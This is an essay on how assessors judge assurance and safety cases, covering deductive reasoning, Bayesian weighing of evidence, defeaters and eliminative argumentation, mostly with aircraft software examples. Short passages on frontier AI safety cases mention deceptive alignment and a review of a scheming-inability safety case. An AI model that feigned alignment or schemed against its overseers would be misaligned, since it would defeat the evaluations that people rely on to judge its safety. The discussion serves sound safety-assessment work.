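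If physicists cannot list every condition their theories depend on, engineers are unlikely to do so for an aircraft. A step that looks deductive may depend on a condition that nobody has thought of, so on this view every reasoning step is really inductive. Engineers call this problem "unknown unknowns". Some researchers, including Cassano, Chechik and their colleagues, have concluded that complexity and uncertainty prevent assurance arguments from being deductive.

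Rushby notes that some philosophers reject Hempel's problem, but his main reply, which does not depend on them, is to turn the doubt into a claim that needs evidence. For example, an argument might conclude that a system is safe because the developers have dealt with each hazard on a list. A hazard missing from the list would be a counterexample, so the developers add a sideclaim that the list is complete and support it with evidence about the method of hazard analysis and how diligently people applied it. This makes the step deductive and moves the doubt to an evidential step, where assessors expect to weigh uncertain evidence.

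Rushby insists that this is not a trick, and it does help in practice, because the doubt is now explicit and reviewers can ask to see the evidence about it. But an overlooked hazard is exactly as likely as before. The evidence that the list is complete also depends on provisos of its own, and Rushby stops the regress by asking only that this evidence be good enough. Once the completeness claim passes its threshold, it counts as a fact in the rest of the argument, and readers who see only deductive steps above it may forget how uncertain it was. Assessors should therefore mention such claims in their report even when they accept them.

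His second reply is to ask what anyone gains by calling every step inductive. If all steps get the same label, a reviewer cannot use it to find the weak ones. This is a fair point, but it does not apply to an author who labels only the few steps that seem doubtful.

Rushby also thinks that deductive steps make reviewers work harder. In a deductive step, the writer commits to a definite set of conditions under which the claim holds ("this is where we make our stand"), whereas an inductive step allows that there may be others. His view is plausible, since one counterexample is enough to refute a deductive step, but he has no experiment to support it, and the word "deductive" might equally make some reviewers less careful.

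These replies are good reasons to write down the known provisos, along with a claim that the list is complete. They don't refute Hempel, though, and Rushby concedes that nobody can be sure of having found every proviso.

### Arguments that say "almost certainly"

Toulmin had a more radical objection. He thought that formal logic is too concerned with certainty to describe how people reason about practical matters, and in 1958 he proposed a model of argument with six elements. The unreachable-code case could look like this:

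| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The program contains no unreachable code |
| Grounds | The results of testing and static analysis |
| Warrant (why the grounds support the claim) | Programs with such results rarely contain unreachable code |
| Backing (support for the warrant) | Experience with earlier programs |
| Qualifier | Almost certainly |
| Rebuttal | Unless the release includes files that neither method covered |

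The developers of GSN and CAE credit Toulmin as an influence, but neither notation normally uses his qualifier. Rushby thinks a case with inductive steps should have qualifiers, so that readers can tell which steps are meant to be conclusive.

Rushby otherwise regards Toulmin's influence as unfortunate. In formal logic, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument has to accept its conclusion, whatever the subject. Toulmin gives up this separation between reasoning and subject matter. Rushby sees the appeal of this in ethics or aesthetics, where people may not agree on any premises. But he argues that in assurance the doubts are about facts, and developers can express them in the premises without changing the logic.

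Toulmin's rebuttal translates well into a deductive step. "Unless the release includes files that neither method covered" becomes the sideclaim "every file was covered by both methods". The qualifier is harder to translate. If the warrant is that such programs rarely contain unreachable code, a deductive version needs the premise that this program is not an exception. The only support for that premise may be the same experience with earlier programs that supports the warrant. Rushby would weigh that experience in an evidential step, so under either scheme the assessor has to judge how likely an exception is.

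Little experimental evidence supports Toulmin's model. Adelman and colleagues asked people to use the model to judge the arguments in two invented magazine articles. The results were inconclusive, and Rushby notes that the task was not much like assessing an assurance case.

### Separate confidence arguments

Developers often add "confidence claims" to a step, which are meant to make readers surer of it but aren't premises, so the step's conclusion could still follow if they were false. These claims can accumulate until readers lose track of the main argument. Hawkins and colleagues proposed moving them to a separate confidence argument. Diemert and colleagues describe the two arguments as meeting at "assurance claim points", which appear as shaded rectangles on the lines of a GSN diagram. A manager can read the main argument without interruption, and a specialist who doubts a step can follow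 its rectangle to the developers' reasons for trusting that step.

Rushby accepts that a separate confidence argument makes cases easier to read, but he objects that Hawkins and colleagues give no guidance on how much a confidence claim contributes to an inductive step, or on how many claims are enough. Developers may therefore add many just in case. This is a serious gap for an assessor, but it doesn't count against using the separate argument for explanation. Rushby's own method also requires authors to explain in writing why each step holds, and a confidence argument could be a good place to do so.

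Reviewers can test each confidence claim by supposing it is false. If the main claim no longer follows, the confidence claim is a premise and belongs in the main argument. Rushby illustrates this with a deliberately flawed version of the requirements argument, in which traceability is only a confidence claim and "algorithms are accurate" replaces it as a subclaim. If the traceability claim is false, the high-level requirements can contain behaviour that nobody asked for, so traceability has to be a premise.

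DO-178C also has an objective that each high-level requirement be verifiable. If this objective is not met, the compliance and traceability subclaims still imply the main claim. Verifiability affects only how well engineers could check compliance, and one of Rushby's suggested arrangements attaches the objective to the evidence for the compliance subclaim.

### A milder standard

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, ask for deductive steps "whenever possible". They call their standard natural language deductivism, which treats an argument in ordinary language as an attempt at a deductive proof from premises that are reasonable or plausible instead of certain. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the name as a criticism, because she thought this approach misrepresents informal argument. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the name "with pride" because they consider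 an assurance case more structured than an everyday debate.

In Rushby's 2020 account, only the premises that come from evidence may be merely plausible. The 2022 version also allows the reasoning steps to be merely plausible, so a reviewer can accept a step because its justification is convincing, while knowing that it could be wrong. Such a step still differs from an inductive step because its author claims to have listed every premise that matters, so a single counterexample shows that the step needs repair.

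Developers do not have to meet this standard from the start. While a case is unfinished, Bloomfield and Rushby let them mark a doubtful step as inductive, attach a defeater to it, or add a subclaim that something may be missing. The last option is useful because nobody can supply evidence for such a vague subclaim, so the case remains visibly incomplete until the developers find the missing premise or decide that there isn't one.

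If a step is still inductive after all this, Rushby's fallback is to ignore the subclaims beneath it and weigh all the evidence below the step together. He dislikes this solution because it discards the structure that made it possible to review the argument.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses the name "natural language deductivism" for a looser rule, which lets inductive steps stay in a finished case. Deductive steps must be valid, and inductive steps must cross a threshold of probability or credibility set in advance. AI developers have few strict implications to work with, so they can meet this rule more easily. However, somebody has to estimate whether each inductive step crosses the threshold, and facts elsewhere in the case can still undermine the step, as with Peterson. Two assessors who call a case logically sound may mean different things, so each should say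 which rule they applied.

It is an open question how often developers can meet the stricter rule at a reasonable cost. *PLACIDUS* describes formally verifying every step as costly and suggests templates as one way to make sound arguments easier to write. Bloomfield and Rushby limit developers to five kinds of step, most of which come with a sideclaim. Rushby expects deductive steps to be easier in cases about software correctness than in cases about safety, but says this needs to be tested by experiment.

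### Four questions for each step

Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, offer a procedure that does not require deductive steps. They call it iTest, for isolate, iterate, interrogate and integrate. The reviewer isolates each single step with its conclusion, premises and reasoning, and works through the case until every step has been questioned. The four questions spell "SPRY":

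- **Is the Syntax proper?** The conclusion and premises must be statements that are true or false. "Testing must reveal no errors" fails, but "Testing reveals no errors" passes. Any term without a well-known, unambiguous meaning also needs a definition, so "traceable" in the requirements example would fail here.
- **Are the Premises acceptable?** Each one has to be believable and relevant to the conclusion.
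- **Is the Reasoning acceptable?** It has to be relevant and consistent with current knowledge.
- **Is saying "Yes" to the conclusion justified?** The reviewer needs to know how much confidence the decision requires, and then judge whether the argument provides it.

A step that passes is "cogent", meaning it rationally justifies believing the conclusion to the required standard of confidence. The final question is a strength of the method because it makes reviewers settle that standard before they give a verdict. The standard depends on the system, so a step that passes for a coffee machine could fail for a flight computer.

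iTest's question about reasoning is less demanding than Rushby's check. Tracing requirements in the wrong direction is relevant to whether the two documents match and doesn't contradict anything engineers know, but it doesn't rule out extra behaviour. A reviewer using iTest would do well to look for a counterexample here too.

To combine the results, the reviewer checks whether every step is cogent and whether every path through the argument ends in premises that people believe. An argument could pass both checks and still leave considerable doubt about the top claim if it has a long chain of steps that each leave a little doubt.

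Holloway and Wasson claimed only that the procedure was ready for a trial, not that anyone had used it in this form on a real project. Diemert and colleagues report some early use in aerospace since then.

### Missing steps in AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues criticise a safety case template by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests on evidence with no argument in between. Every branch of a case has to end in an evidential step, where evidence directly supports a claim, but this claim goes far beyond what a test can show. Suppose a model fails every hacking task because the testers gave it poor instructions, and a criminal later succeeds with better ones. The test results would be accurate, but the claim would be false. To rule this out, the developers need a reasoning step with further premises,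 for example that the testers got the best performance they could out of the model and that the tasks resembled real attacks.

The same check reveals a gap in the example that Feakins and colleagues offer as an improvement. Their top claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They support it by arguing that the developers have controlled two hazardous events: the system's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. But a system could be safe in both respects and still help someone shut down a power grid.

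Feakins and colleagues present the two events only as examples, so their argument is unfinished rather than fallacious. To finish it, they would need a sideclaim that the list of hazardous events is complete. They write that it is currently unclear which events frontier AI developers should identify, so the evidence for that sideclaim would be weak.

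## Judging whether the evidence is strong enough

The assessor has to ask how likely a counterexample to an evidential step is. Finding one does not show whether the evidence is strong enough, because there nearly always is one. For example, a faulty program can still do well in its tests.

Each item of evidence supports the claim to some degree, and the assessor compares the items' combined weight with the threshold. Rushby explains that engineers need several items because they can directly observe few of the properties they care about. They can measure a length, for example, but they have to infer a program's correctness from indirect and imprecise observations.

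### What was measured and what it shows

Bloomfield and Rushby split the use of evidence into two steps. The evidence first supports a measured claim, which reports what the engineers observed, such as "the tests exercised 98% of the executable code". The measured claim then supports a useful claim, which states what the observation means for the case, such as "the program contains no unreachable code".

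The second step needs a theory of how coverage relates to unreachable code. Code that has run in a test is reachable, so 100% coverage would show that the tested version has no unreachable code. At 98%, the remaining code may be unreachable, or the tests may have missed it.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a Second World War example to show how this step can go wrong. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Damaged planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engine. This measured claim was accurate, but the useful claim it seemed to support, that the fuselage should be protected, was wrong because the counts came only from planes that had returned. They showed that a plane could survive many hits to the fuselage, and suggested that planes with heavy engine damage had been lost. Abraham Wald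 therefore recommended putting armour where there were no holes.

Bloomfield and Rushby normally treat the measured claim as certain, because it only reports the evidence. That is reasonable once someone has audited the evidence. If doubt remains, for example about whether the coverage tool miscounts, they let the assessor include a separate probability for it.

### Confidence and discrimination

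Let C be the useful claim and E the evidence. P(C) is the assessor's confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence (the prior), and P(C|E) is the confidence afterwards (the posterior). The evidence supports the claim if it raises that confidence:

P(C|E) > P(C)

This does not show how strong the support is. P(C|E) alone doesn't show it either, because it may be high only because the assessor was confident from the start. Here are two invented test campaigns:

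| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the tests | 95% | 50% |
| Chance of these results if the claim is true | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of these results if the claim is false | 60% | 5% |
| Confidence after the tests | 96.6% | 94.7% |

For campaign A, 950 of 1,000 hypothetical programs are free of unreachable code. Of those 950, 855 would get these results, as would 30 of the 50 programs that contain unreachable code. Confidence that a program with these results has no unreachable code is therefore 855 out of 885, or 96.6%. Campaign A ends with the higher confidence, although most faulty programs would also have passed it.

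A confirmation measure is a number for how well evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation. Bloomfield and Rushby often use one that I. J. Good developed from his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing:

log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]

The ratio inside the brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.5 for campaign A and 18 for campaign B. With base-10 logarithms, Good's measure is 0.18 for A and 1.26 for B. The measure is zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

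The likelihood ratio is also the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds. In campaign A, the odds start at 19 to 1 and rise to 28.5 to 1, which again gives a probability of 96.6%. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition, so the log-odds after the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the weight of evidence (*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, 2025). An assessor can add the weights of several items if the items are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false.

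Test results are often not independent, because a fault that one set of tests missed will probably be missed by similar tests. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a claim after one successful test campaign. If a second, similar campaign would succeed with probability 99% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false, its success would raise the confidence only to 90.8%. If static analysis would instead give a clean report with probability 95% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, a clean report would raise the confidence from 90% to 97.7%. Bloomfield and Rushby derive the general rule that the best additional evidence is unlikely given the evidence so far, but likely if the claim is true.

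A high likelihood ratio is not enough either. In another of their examples, 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects every case but also comes back positive for 10% of healthy people. The likelihood ratio is 10, yet only about 9% of those who test positive have the disease. People asked for this probability answer 85% on average. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these people are reporting how strongly the test supports the diagnosis instead of how probable the diagnosis is. An assessor could make the same mistake, so it helps to ask for the two judgements separately. In their 2025 report, they use a confirmation measure to decide whether the evidence discriminates well enough, then take P(C|E) as the confidence in the claim.

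There are many other confirmation measures, and they can rank evidence differently. John Maynard Keynes's measure is the logarithm of P(C|E)/P(C). Suppose one item of evidence raises confidence from 50% to 90%, and another raises it from 90% to 99%. Keynes's ratio is higher for the first item (1.8 against 1.1), but Good's ratio is higher for the second (11 against 9).

Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong, but Keynes's measure can't increase much when the prior is already high, as it often is for a well-engineered system. They call a Keynes score of 0.26 "rather lukewarm" for evidence that raises an expert's confidence from 50% to 90%, though the score would be only 0.30 if the evidence made the expert completely certain. Good's measure has no upper limit, so it is the better choice for setting a threshold.

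### The ace of hearts

Evidence can support a claim without supporting everything that follows from it. In an example Rushby takes from a talk by the philosopher Brandon Fitelson, someone draws a card at random from an ordinary pack and says only that it is an ace.

| Claim | Probability before | Probability after learning "ace" |
|---|---|---|
| The card is the ace of hearts | 1/52 | 1/4 |
| The card is red | 1/2 | 1/2 |

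Learning that a card drawn from a standard deck is an ace makes it 13 times as probable that the card is the ace of hearts. It doesn't change the probability that the card is red, even though the ace of hearts must be red. Yablo and Fitelson's *When Confirmation Transmits* gives a similar example in which the evidence is that the card is black.

This is a problem for assurance cases because they build deductive steps on evidence. Suppose a coverage report shows that the tests exercised all the code, but not which release the engineers tested. The report supports the claim "the tests exercised all the code in release 4" because it makes one part of that claim much more likely. But it provides no evidence for the other part, that the engineers tested release 4, so a later step that relied on that part would be unsupported.

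Rushby's remedy is to demand evidence for every part of a claim. A threshold for P(C|E) also helps, because a claim cannot be more probable than something it entails. If an assessor accepts "ace of hearts" only when it is at least 95% probable, "red" must be at least 95% probable too. The card example shows the problem with accepting a claim merely because the evidence has made it more likely. Even with a threshold, it is still worth checking each part, because the 95% may depend partly on an unchecked assumption, such as which release the engineers tested.

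### Where thresholds come from

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a threshold as a balance between cost and confidence, which people often strike informally and may not state. One way to make it explicit is to use decision theory. Suppose that accepting a false claim would do 99 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. The expected harms are equal at 99% confidence, so the assessor should accept the claim only above that level. An assessor who starts at 90% then needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 11, and one who starts at 50% needs a ratio of at least 99. Agreeing on the figure of 99 for relative harm is the hard part, because it involves comparing possible deaths with delay and expense. The threshold can be lower where accepting a false claim would do less harm.

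A threshold for P(C|E) alone has a serious weakness when people already believe the claim. Those who believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying could have passed almost any such threshold with hardly any new evidence. In his November 2015 paper, Rushby compares the problem with a criminal trial, where a court should convict only on evidence that is very likely if the defendant is guilty and unlikely if the defendant is innocent. A threshold for a confirmation measure similarly reduces the chance of accepting a false claim, but it also leads to rejecting some true ones. Rushby leaves open which kind of threshold to use and wants people to consider several measures when judging the evidence. For a critical claim, it seems safest to require both a high P(C|E) and evidence that distinguishes well between the claim being true and being false.

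In practice, the threshold may be a set of objectives rather than a probability. Rushby expects evidential steps to consist of objectives like those in DO-178C, but better justified. For unreachable code, an objective might be that the tests reach a certain coverage of the executable code and that engineers explain every gap. The probabilities would then be used to choose the objectives.

### A Bayesian network for test results

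The chance that a faulty program passes its tests can depend on several uncertain factors. A Bayesian network is a diagram of such dependencies. Each node stands for an uncertain factor, arrows run from it to the nodes that depend on it, and a table gives its probabilities given the nodes that point to it. Software can then calculate how learning about one node changes the probabilities of the others.

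Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report contains a network for software testing, adapted from one that Littlewood and Wright built in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. It has five nodes:

- **Specification:** this is correct with probability 99%.
- **System:** this is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if it is wrong. A correct system does what people actually require of it.
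- **Testability:** this is high for 95% of correct specifications and 20% of wrong ones.
- **Oracle:** this is whatever decides if a test's output is right, such as a table of expected results. Engineers derive it from the specification. If the specification is correct, the oracle is correct with probability 99% when testability is high and 70% when it is low. If the specification is wrong, these figures drop to 2% and 1%.
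- **Test result:** the probability of passing depends on the system and the oracle, as follows.

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect system | 5% | 30% |

The network is small enough to work through by hand. If nobody has checked testability, the chance of a correct oracle is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 70% = 97.55% for a correct specification, and 0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 1% = 1.2% for a wrong one. An incorrect system with a correct specification therefore passes with probability 0.9755 × 5% + 0.0245 × 30% = 5.6%. Here is the whole calculation for 10,000 imaginary projects:

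| Specification | System | Projects | Chance of passing | Projects that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 9,801 | 98.8% | 9,681 |
| Wrong | Correct | 50 | 50.6% | 25 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 99 | 5.6% | 5.6 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 50 | 29.7% | 14.9 |

About 9,706 of the 9,851 correct systems (98.5%) pass the tests, as do about 20.4 of the 149 incorrect systems (13.7%). Passing therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 7.2 in favor of correctness.

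If the developers begin testing only when the specification's testability is high, 9,425 of the 10,000 projects remain, 9,405 with correct specifications and 20 with wrong ones. The same calculation then gives pass rates of 99.4% for correct systems and 7.6% for incorrect ones, which raises the likelihood ratio to about 13.1.

### An error in the published figures

The report gives a different pass rate for incorrect systems, 33.07%. That cannot follow from its own table. An incorrect system passes with probability 5% if the oracle is correct and 30% if it is bad, so the overall rate has to lie between 5% and 30%. Other results in the report are affected too:

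| | Report | From its tables | Report, high testability | From its tables, high testability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct system passes | 98.53% | 98.53% | 99.45% | 99.45% |
| Incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.70% | 13.33% | 7.58% |
| System correct, given a pass | 99.49% | 99.79% | 99.85% | 99.91% |
| System correct, given a failure | 59.21% | 52.96% | 36.33% | 34.86% |

Replacing the 30% in the table with six sevenths, or about 85.7%, reproduces all the published results exactly, so the software probably used a different number from the one in print. Rushby's November 2015 paper has the same table and the same 33.07%, so the mismatch is ten years old.

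(The report also gives simpler figures for the oracle, 95% and 2%, before it introduces testability. They would make the pass rates 97.3% and 14.1%, so they do not explain the mismatch.)

The error makes testing look like weaker evidence than the printed tables imply, with a likelihood ratio of about 3 instead of 7.2. Because the prior was already 98.5%, the error barely changes the confidence after a pass, which is 99.49% with the lower ratio and 99.79% with the higher one. Someone who looked only at that confidence would hardly notice that more than twice as many faulty systems were passing the tests.

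### How fragile the probabilities are

Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked the network's numbers "from the air". Real numbers would be hard to get, because even this small network needs 13 probabilities for a single body of test evidence, and a project rarely has records of, say, how often a bad oracle passes an incorrect system. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) compare three methods for calculating confidence and estimate that the Bayesian network method takes more effort on average than Certus, one of the alternatives.

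Assessors can ask experts to express probabilities in words instead of numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale on which "confident" stands for 90%, "surprised" for 10% and "very surprised" for 1%. Suppose an expert is confident that a sound program would pass its tests. The likelihood ratio is 9 if the expert would be surprised to see a faulty program pass and 90 if the expert would be very surprised, so the expert's choice of words could change the verdict.

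Asking an expert the same question in different ways can reveal some of these problems, although consistent answers can still be wrong. By Bayes' theorem, P(C|E)/P(C) must equal P(E|C)/P(E), so an expert who estimates all four probabilities may find that the estimates don't satisfy this equation.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* conjectures that it would be very difficult to reach high confidence in the lowest claims of a case when those claims depend on uncertain future outcomes. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) compared how likely the evidence would be if each claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. They reported the result in five verbal grades because the likelihoods were so subjective and the items of evidence overlapped.

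### What "what if" exercises can show

Rushby thinks such a network is useful mainly for exploring how its parts affect one another. An assessor changes one number at a time and sees which changes matter.

In the testing example, Bloomfield and Rushby partly blame the oracle's poor quality for the incorrect systems that pass. But if the oracle were always right whenever the specification was correct, the pass rate for incorrect systems would fall only from 13.7% to 13.3%. Nearly three quarters of the incorrect systems that pass have a wrong specification, and a wrong specification usually produces a bad oracle too.

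This also explains why the testability check helps. Most of its benefit in the model comes from screening out wrong specifications, only 20% of which have high testability, although Bloomfield and Rushby present the check as a way to get a better oracle. Before relying on it, an assessor should ask whether wrong specifications really are that much harder to test, since a specification can be clear and testable and still be wrong.

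The developers could instead have a separate team write the oracle from the original requirements, so that it does not inherit the specification's mistakes. If that team got the oracle right 97.55% of the time regardless of the specification, only 5.6% of incorrect systems would pass, compared with 7.6% under the testability check. The separate team would be the better option if its oracle was right at least about 90% of the time. That break-even point is the same whether the disputed entry in the table is 30% or 85.7%, so the developers could compare the two options without first deciding which number is right.

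## Searching for objections and handling the doubts that remain

Most of an assurance case consists of reasons to believe its top claim, but assessors also have to look for reasons not to believe it. Rushby compares a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system. In both cases, people search for problems deliberately, investigate each one and decide what to do about it.

### Three kinds of defeater

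The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the claim does not follow from its support, although it might still be true. Later writers added undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the evidence or premises.

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) illustrates all three with the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the conclusion is false (rebutting). If both his parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda, his birth there did not make him British, but he could have become British in another way (undercutting). If he was born in London, the premise is false, though he may well still be British (undermining).

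Here is one of each kind for the claim that release 4 of the aircraft program contains no unreachable code:

| Kind | Defeater | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Release 4 contains a debugging routine that no input can reach | The claim is false |
| Undercutting | The engineers measured coverage on the source code, and the compiler added code of its own | The figures are accurate but do not cover the whole executable file |
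| Undermining | The coverage tool counts some code as tested that never ran | The figures are wrong |

The kind of defeater affects the repair. If the debugging routine exists, the developers have to change the program or weaken the claim. In the other two situations the program may be fine, and a new measurement could be enough.

### How to find defeaters

For a reasoning step, the assessor looks for counterexamples. It can help to imagine that the failure has already happened. Suppose the testing and static analysis subclaims were both true, but a maintenance engineer still found unreachable code a year later. One explanation is that neither method covered the bought-in library. Another is that the engineers tested the program with a debugging option switched on, but the airline received it with the option switched off, which made the debugging routine unreachable in service.

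For an evidential step, the assessor imagines a faulty product that passes the checks. Suppose release 4 does contain an unreachable routine, but the tests reached 98% coverage and the analysis tool gave no warning. There are several ways this could happen:

- The routine is in the untested 2%, and an engineer mistook it for error-handling code that is hard to trigger.
- The tool cannot work out which routine a certain instruction calls. It assumes that the instruction could call any of them, so it treats the debugging routine as reachable.
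- The test results came from release 3, which did not contain the routine.

Each of these is a defeater that the assessor can ask the developers to rule out.

Nearly all evidence is incomplete, and Rushby doesn't want reviewers to treat every gap as a fatal objection. He calls defeat "graduated" when evidence falls short by degrees, as 98% coverage does. Developers can reduce the shortfall with more tests or longer reviews, and the assessor sets a threshold for what remains. Defeat is "noetic" when something wrong or missing removes the whole basis of the evidence. Test results from the wrong release are an example, because no number of tests on release 3 would show what release 4 contains. Developers must eliminate noetic defeaters.

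Barrett and colleagues, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend searching for objections in stages. The team that writes the case first holds sessions to find its weaknesses. Experts from elsewhere in the organisation then look for more, followed by outsiders. The team revises the case after each stage. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the defence and prosecution are biased in opposite directions, so their biases largely cancel out. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a prosecutor can usually compel people to produce evidence, whereas an outside reviewer of a company's safety case may see only what the company chooses to share.

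Their best example of what outsiders can add is a review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved partly credited the evaluators' different mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Language models may also be able to suggest objections, and *CoDefeater* (2024) describes a trial of this on two assurance cases.

### From suspicion to verdict

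A defeater often starts as a vague suspicion that something is wrong with a step. Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers attach such a suspicion to the case and make it more specific as they investigate. Until they settle it, the claim it affects counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim above it. The claim doesn't count as false, because most defeaters only remove its support. If the coverage tool miscounts, for example, the claim that the program has no unreachable code loses its support but may still be true.

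Under this strict rule, a single open defeater anywhere leaves the top claim unsupported. *Certus* (2025) presents a language for calculating confidence in assurance cases, in which a defeater only lowers confidence in the claim above it, and people can judge how credible the defeater is. This is convenient while the work is unfinished, but it could make it easier to approve a system with a serious objection still open.

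Refuting a defeater (showing that it is wrong) often means finding a defeater for it. In a standard example from philosophy, we see Tom Grabit steal a book from the library. His mother says that Tom is away and that his identical twin was in the library, which gives us a reason to doubt what we saw. But she has dementia, and Tom has no twin, so we were right. In the aircraft case, a reviewer might point to a known bug in the coverage tool, and the developers might reply that the bug affects only an older version.

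Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping refuted defeaters in the record, because later reviewers will probably have the same doubts. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers and found that developers document defeaters inconsistently. They propose a standard card for each defeater, which records who raised it and how, which part of the system it affects, how serious it is, what the developers did about it and what risk remains. If the developers dismissed the defeater, the card also gives their reason. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet studied whether the cards help reviewers.

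### Eliminative argumentation

In 1620, Francis Bacon proposed that people could establish a scientific theory by eliminating the reasons it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues built on this idea, called eliminative induction, to develop a method for assurance cases called eliminative argumentation. Developers using this method list the ways a system could be unsafe and try to rule out each one, instead of trying to confirm that the system is safe.

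Goodenough and colleagues measure progress with what the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called Baconian probability. If reviewers have raised n defeaters and the developers have eliminated i of them, the Baconian probability of the claim is i/n.

The worked example is a program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that causes a failure every time the block runs. The only evidence is a test that ran blocks 1, 2 and 4 successfully.

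| Kind | Defeaters | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Block 1 contains such an error, and likewise for blocks 2, 3 and 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Undermining | The method of judging the test result is unreliable; the test was on a different version; the record of which blocks ran is wrong | 0 of 3 |
| Undercutting | Every block could run successfully and one could still contain such an error | 1 of 1 |

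The undercutting defeater fails by definition, because a block with an egregious error can't run successfully. The Baconian probability is therefore 4/8, meaning that there were eight reasons for doubt and four are still open. It should not be read as 50% or simplified to 1/2. A score of 0/8 would mean that nobody had eliminated any of the defeaters yet, not that the claim was false.

An obvious objection, which Goodenough and colleagues raise themselves, is that a Baconian probability is not a probability in the ordinary sense. If each block has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an egregious error, the program is 99.6% likely to be free of them before any test and 99.9% likely afterwards. The Baconian probability for the rebutting defeaters alone rises from 0/4 to 3/4. They prefer the Baconian figures because these better explain why the test should make people more confident.

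That is a good reason to use the count as an explanation, but someone deciding whether to release the program also needs to know how likely it is to contain an error. They suggest putting the probability into the claim, as in "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and counting the defeaters of that claim, but a score of 7/8 for the new claim still wouldn't show how likely it is to be true.

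The score also depends on how the author divides the argument. The example program has only two paths, and the test followed one of them. If the author had listed a possible error on each path rather than in each block, the same test would have scored 1/2 instead of 3/4. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people cannot compare scores between arguments. They point out that one reason for doubt remains in both versions.

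I think the most damaging objection is that easy defeaters inflate the score. A team with 4/8 could raise twelve trivial objections, answer them all and report 16/20, even though the same four serious problems remained open. A reviewer who found another serious problem would lower the score. Goodenough and colleagues agreed in 2012 that the score should take account of how likely or important each defeater is, but left this for later work. Weights would make padding less effective, but somebody would have to estimate them, and scoring would no longer be as simple as counting. Gohar and colleagues also worry that developers could game audits. They want each defeater to have a reason and a severity rating, which would make trivial ones easier to spot.

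These problems affect the score much more than the method. Bloomfield and Rushby cite reports of successful use of eliminative argumentation on real systems, and a team can use it without calculating i/n. In the example, a list of the four open questions would help a decision-maker more than "4/8".

### Does answering an objection raise confidence?

Diemert and colleagues describe two positions on what happens when developers refute a defeater. On the "deductive" view, the argument returns to where it was before anyone raised the defeater. On the "defeasible reasoning" view, the developers gain some confidence by finding and answering it. Bloomfield and Rushby follow the deductive view when they judge whether a claim has support, while Goodenough and colleagues hold that confidence grows with each defeater eliminated.

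Much of this dispute is about whether an assessor's starting confidence already allows for the doubt. Suppose the evidence justifies 94% confidence that the rest of the program contains no unreachable code, and there is a separate 4% chance that the bought-in library contains some. An assessor who has allowed for the library from the start is about 90% confident in the whole program (0.94 × 0.96). When the developers show that the library is clean, this assessor's confidence rises to 94%. A second assessor, who has never thought about the library, starts at 94%. This assessor's confidence drops to 90% when a reviewer mentions the library, then returns to 94% when the developers answer, with no net gain.

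The search can also provide evidence about problems nobody has named. Suppose an assessor has 10% doubt about a claim, and a thorough search would have a 60% chance of finding the flaw if there were one. If the search produces only false alarms, the doubt should fall to about 4.3%. A careless search with a 5% chance of finding the flaw would reduce it only to about 9.5%, even if it produced twenty objections and the developers refuted them all. So the defeasible view is right that a search can increase confidence, but the increase depends on the quality of the search rather than the number of defeaters it produced.

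If a search finds many real problems, assessors should suspect that others remain even after the developers fix those.

### Which defeaters to tackle first

A large case may have more open defeaters than a team can investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues propose a way to choose the order:

1. Start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, such as those that challenge a reasoning step.
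2. Then take those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if they turned out to be true, because such changes can make other work obsolete.
3. Give the rest a score and start with the highest.

In the aircraft case, the team would look into the uncovered library before the accuracy of the coverage tool, since the library threatens the step to the top claim. The score for the remaining defeaters is

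(probability × its weight + impact × its weight) / (effort × its weight)

Probability is the chance that the defeater is true, impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater, and effort is a rating between 0 and 1. The formula therefore assumes that refuting a defeater raises confidence, although Barrett and colleagues leave that question open elsewhere.

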